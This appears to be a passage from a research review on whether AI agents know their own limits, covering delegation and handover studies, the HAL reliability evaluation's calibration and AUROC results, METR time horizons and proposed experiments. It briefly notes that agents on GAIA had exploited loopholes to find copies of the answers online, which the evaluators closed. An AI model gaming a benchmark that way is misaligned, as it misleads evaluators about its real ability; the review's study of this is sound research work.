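*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for knowledge inside the model. Small models learned through reinforcement learning to choose, before answering, whether to solve a problem or delegate it. A choice earned a reward if it matched the original model's results over five attempts. The table gives total accuracy on mathematics when delegated problems went to the much larger Qwen3-235B.

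| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60% | 69% |
| Untrained model chooses | 64% | 70% |
| Random choice | 65% | 72% |
| Trained model chooses | 73% | 80% |
| Large model only | 86% | 86% |

Random and trained selection used the same number of calls to the large model, so the eight-point difference comes from choosing the right problems. MIRROR has no such comparison. The models' ability to solve problems also did not decline.

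The trained models did more than recognise which test a problem came from. Shuffling the decisions among problems from the same test made them worse in all six models studied. Training on mathematics or science also improved decisions about 722 programming problems, which a record of only those subjects would not have covered. On these problems, the decisions matched the model's own success more closely than they matched another model's success, so they reflected more than general difficulty. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and each problem was a single question rather than a long task.

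### Evidence that appears during the task

On a long task, the most useful information may not exist until the work has begun. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) uses a rule that starts each task with a cheap model and can permanently hand it over to a stronger one. The rule adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated or invalid actions and stalled progress. It hands the task over when the total is high enough, given how likely the stronger model is to succeed at that kind of task.

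In a simulation, the handover rule succeeded on 73.5% of tasks, compared with 62.4% for choosing a model before the start, at nearly the same cost. The rule succeeded on 71.4% when it used only the signs of trouble and on 66.6% without them. The size of these gains depends on how informative the researchers made each signal. In 274 real runs of household tasks in ALFWorld, the rule solved 159, while handing over at a fixed step solved 137 at a similar cost. Like the monitor for blocked agents, the rule uses what happens in the current run instead of asking the model how it is doing.

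In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got better results from the opposite order, in which a strong model starts and a cheap one finishes. They trained a separate detector to predict from the record, after every turn, whether the rest of the job had become simple enough to hand over. Over 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, this cut costs by an average of 65.9% and mostly preserved accuracy. Part of the saving comes from counting models that can run on a local computer as free.

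In another test, the strong model was told to decide for itself when to hand over, with a description of a good moment to do so. On 113 software tasks, Kimi K3 never handed over, GLM-5.3 did so 6 times and GPT-5.6 Sol did so every time. These models are much newer than most of those in MIRROR, so unreliable control isn't confined to old models. But the strong models were handing over work they could do in order to save money, which is a different decision from recognising work they can't do.

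## Whether agents have improved without knowing themselves better

Agents now complete far longer tasks than they did two years ago, but some of the newest models still misjudge when to hand over their work. If agents became this much more competent without knowing themselves better, self-knowledge can't be the main reason they improved. The HAL Reliability Evaluation, part of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, tracks both competence and self-knowledge.

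Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In late November 2026, the team's online leaderboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still had no later models.

### What the evaluation measures

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading or programming, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference answer. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer with a request, such as changing a booking. It succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state.

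Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently solves the task will wrongly look overconfident. They also closed loopholes in their GAIA set-up that had let agents find copies of the answers online.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The team scored four aspects of its behaviour from 0 to 1.

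| Aspect | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How rarely the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how mild the breaches are |

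Outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. In five attempts, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety reported separately. The project's *Key Findings* page also describes abstention as part of the evaluation, but the leaderboard has no score for it.

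The researchers measured confidence by asking each agent, after it had finished, to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100. The agent could see its whole run and was told to consider any errors it had met. The rating had no effect on what happened next, so the agent couldn't use it to try again or to decline.

### What improved

The next table compares three of the models: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The figures come from the evaluation's GAIA page, *Benchmark*, and from its airline pages for the three models. The calibration score is 1 minus ECE, so higher is better.

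| Model | Release | Test | Accuracy | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | airline | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | airline | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | airline | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

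Averaged over both tests, accuracy rose from 17% for Claude 3 Haiku to 71% for GPT-5.5, while overall reliability rose only from 0.69 to 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability lags behind capability. Reliability rose less partly because it started higher. Even Haiku scored 0.92 for robustness, which left little room to improve. GPT-5.5 closed about half of Haiku's gap to perfect reliability and about two-thirds of its gap to perfect accuracy. Overall reliability is also a poor measure of self-knowledge, because only a third of the score depends on the agent's confidence.

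Calibration clearly improved, but part of the improvement may be due only to higher accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be 100% sure would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise as it solved more tasks, even if it learned nothing about itself. The three most accurate agents on GAIA solved 73% to 79% of the questions and had calibration scores of 0.76 to 0.79, hardly better than if they had always claimed to be sure. Some of the remaining error is underconfidence, since Claude Opus 4.7 consistently underrated itself on GAIA. Other agents scored well above their accuracy, including one that solved 68.5% of the questions and scored 0.97.

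The trend in discrimination differed from test to test. On GAIA, the three most accurate agents had AUROCs of 0.57, 0.72 and 0.63, no better than Haiku's 0.73. Across all 15 agents, accuracy correlated at about 0.8 with calibration and −0.3 with AUROC, though with so few agents the second correlation could easily be due to chance.

On the airline tasks, discrimination generally improved. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the customer's replies give the agent a clue to whether it has succeeded. But there are only 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5's failures add up to about five tasks' worth, so its AUROC is imprecise. Rabanser and colleagues also found that, for most models, keeping only the airline tasks on which the agent was most confident raised accuracy no more than keeping tasks at random. The claim that discrimination did not improve therefore fits the GAIA results well but the airline results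 less well.

### The case against self-knowledge as the driver

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon on its mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives the same rate for earlier METR data, up from about threefold a year before 2024. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report*, most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR has had to find longer ones.

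Together, the two trends suggest that agents became much more capable without becoming much better at telling their successes from their failures. If so, the progress came from other improvements, such as knowing more, reasoning better and using tools more skilfully.

The trends cover different work, so they don't directly show that agents have improved without knowing themselves better. METR's tasks are mostly software, while HAL's are question answering and customer service. Agents might have become better at judging their own code but not their web research. However, GAIA accuracy also rose steeply while AUROC did not, so the objection doesn't depend on METR's figures.

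### How self-knowledge can improve accuracy and lower AUROC

Self-knowledge may have contributed to an agent's improvement even if its AUROC stayed flat or fell, because an agent that uses its doubts to fix mistakes removes the failures that were easiest to recognise. The table shows an invented example with two agents and 100 tasks. Both agents state 90% confidence when they have a plausible answer and 10% when a run has clearly broken down.

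| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, 90% confidence | 40 | 80 |
| Plausible wrong answers, 90% confidence | 15 | 15 |
| Broken runs, 10% confidence | 45 | 5 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.625 |

Suppose the newer agent differs only in that it acts on its doubts. It notices 40 of the broken runs, restarts them and gets the right answers. Acting on self-knowledge has doubled its accuracy but lowered its AUROC, because most of its remaining failures are ones that neither agent could detect.

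HAL measures confidence with a single question at the end of a run, so it can't show whether an agent caught its own mistakes along the way. An agent may have doubted a source halfway through, checked it and corrected its answer, which gives it good reason to be confident by the end. An earlier mistake can also be no longer visible by the time of the question. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that a wrong final answer may result from a hidden breakdown much earlier in the run.

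The example shows only that self-knowledge could have played a large role in the figures. They are equally consistent with no role, because a harness that restarted every broken run would produce the same change, as would a model that broke down less often.

### Tests that give no credit for declining

Neither GAIA nor the airline test rewards an agent for admitting that it can't do a task. On GAIA, an agent that says it couldn't find an answer gets the same zero as one that makes up an answer. Like the benchmarks that reward guessing, these tests can't show what an agent would gain by declining.

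Two agents on GAIA were almost equally accurate but differed in AUROC. GPT-5.2 answered 33.2% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.80. Another agent answered 31.8% correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.61.

If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and declining scored zero, GPT-5.2 would score −34 per hundred questions by answering everything, and the other agent would score −36. If each agent declined whenever its confidence fell below the threshold that maximized its score, GPT-5.2 would score about 9 and the other agent almost zero. This calculation assumes that confidence follows two overlapping bell curves, as in the contract example, so it only roughly estimates the real agents' scores.

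Asking for help is a partial exception. GAIA provides nobody to ask, but an airline agent can question the customer. Noticing that it lacks information can therefore raise its score, if the customer's reply helps it make the right change to the database. Accuracy alone doesn't separate this skill from the agent's others.

Because these tests generally give no credit for declining, self-knowledge may have a value that they can't measure, which weakens the objection. But declining never earns a success on GAIA, so better declining can't have caused the rise in accuracy there, which strengthens the objection. On the airline test, an agent can sometimes succeed by refusing a request that the airline's rules forbid, because the right result can be an unchanged database. Recognising such a request, however, takes knowledge of the rules rather than of the agent's own limits. If self-knowledge contributed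 to the rise in accuracy, it probably did so mainly by helping agents check their work, use tools, ask questions or try again.

Better self-knowledge could still lead people to entrust more work to agents without raising the agents' benchmark scores. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. A person who reviews a coding assistant's patch can catch its mistakes, but an unattended agent might refund the wrong customers without anyone noticing. The team called its findings tentative in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, but hoped they would help explain why agents' economic effects have been gradual.

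### Checks that replace self-knowledge

On some tasks, an agent can find out whether it has succeeded without judging itself. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

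When answers are easy to check, an agent can improve in two ways that don't require it to estimate its chances of success accurately. During training, developers can reward right answers automatically on a huge number of problems. During a task, the agent can run a test, read the error message and try again.

Data from the wider HAL project fit this account. According to the slides of *HAL lightning talk*, agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a candidate solution, while five extra steps raised the chance of success by only 3%. The first figure is a correlation, and tasks that are easy to check may also be easier to solve. Still, it suggests that being able to check a solution matters more than having a few extra steps.

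This is the most plausible explanation of how METR's time horizons could grow so fast without a matching improvement in discrimination. It supports the objection for software, but it also suggests that the objection applies less to some other tasks. When an agent searches the web or has to work out what a user wants, it has fewer substitutes for knowing its limits, so progress on software is a poor guide to how much self-knowledge would help with those tasks.

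### Evidence that would settle the question

Successive models differ in more than self-knowledge, and Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for model size, training data and harness design. Even if self-knowledge contributed nothing to past progress, an individual agent might still benefit from more of it. A model might also be more accurate and better calibrated than its predecessor without one improvement having caused the other.

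A direct test would compare agents with equal skill but different self-knowledge. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same amount of computing power, and reward only one of them for accurate confidence. They would first confirm that both copies succeed equally often when they must attempt every task and can't ask for help, use extra checks or restart. They would then give both copies long tasks, penalize failures and interruptions, and let the copies decline tasks, ask for help, use extra checks or restart. If the better-calibrated copy then did better, its self-knowledge would be the likely reason.

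A second comparison could use a single agent, with the harness acting on the agent's real confidence in half of the runs and on confidence values shuffled among the tasks in the other half. Shuffling keeps the average confidence and the number of interventions about the same, but removes any information about which tasks will fail. The difference in results would show how much that information helps performance. Repeating the test on work with and without automatic checks would show whether tests and error messages substitute for self-knowledge.

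Two experiments already come close to this design. Mohsin and colleagues trained a coding agent to catch wrong patches, and Sun and colleagues used a probe to choose tool calls. Each method raised success by a little over three percentage points. In HAL's tests, GPT-5.5 was 24 points more accurate than GPT-5.2, which was released about four months earlier. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the difference is large enough that the kinds of self-knowledge tested so far probably did not produce most of the recent progress. However, neither experiment gave agents credit for declining, so, like HAL's tests, they do not measure the benefit of doing so.
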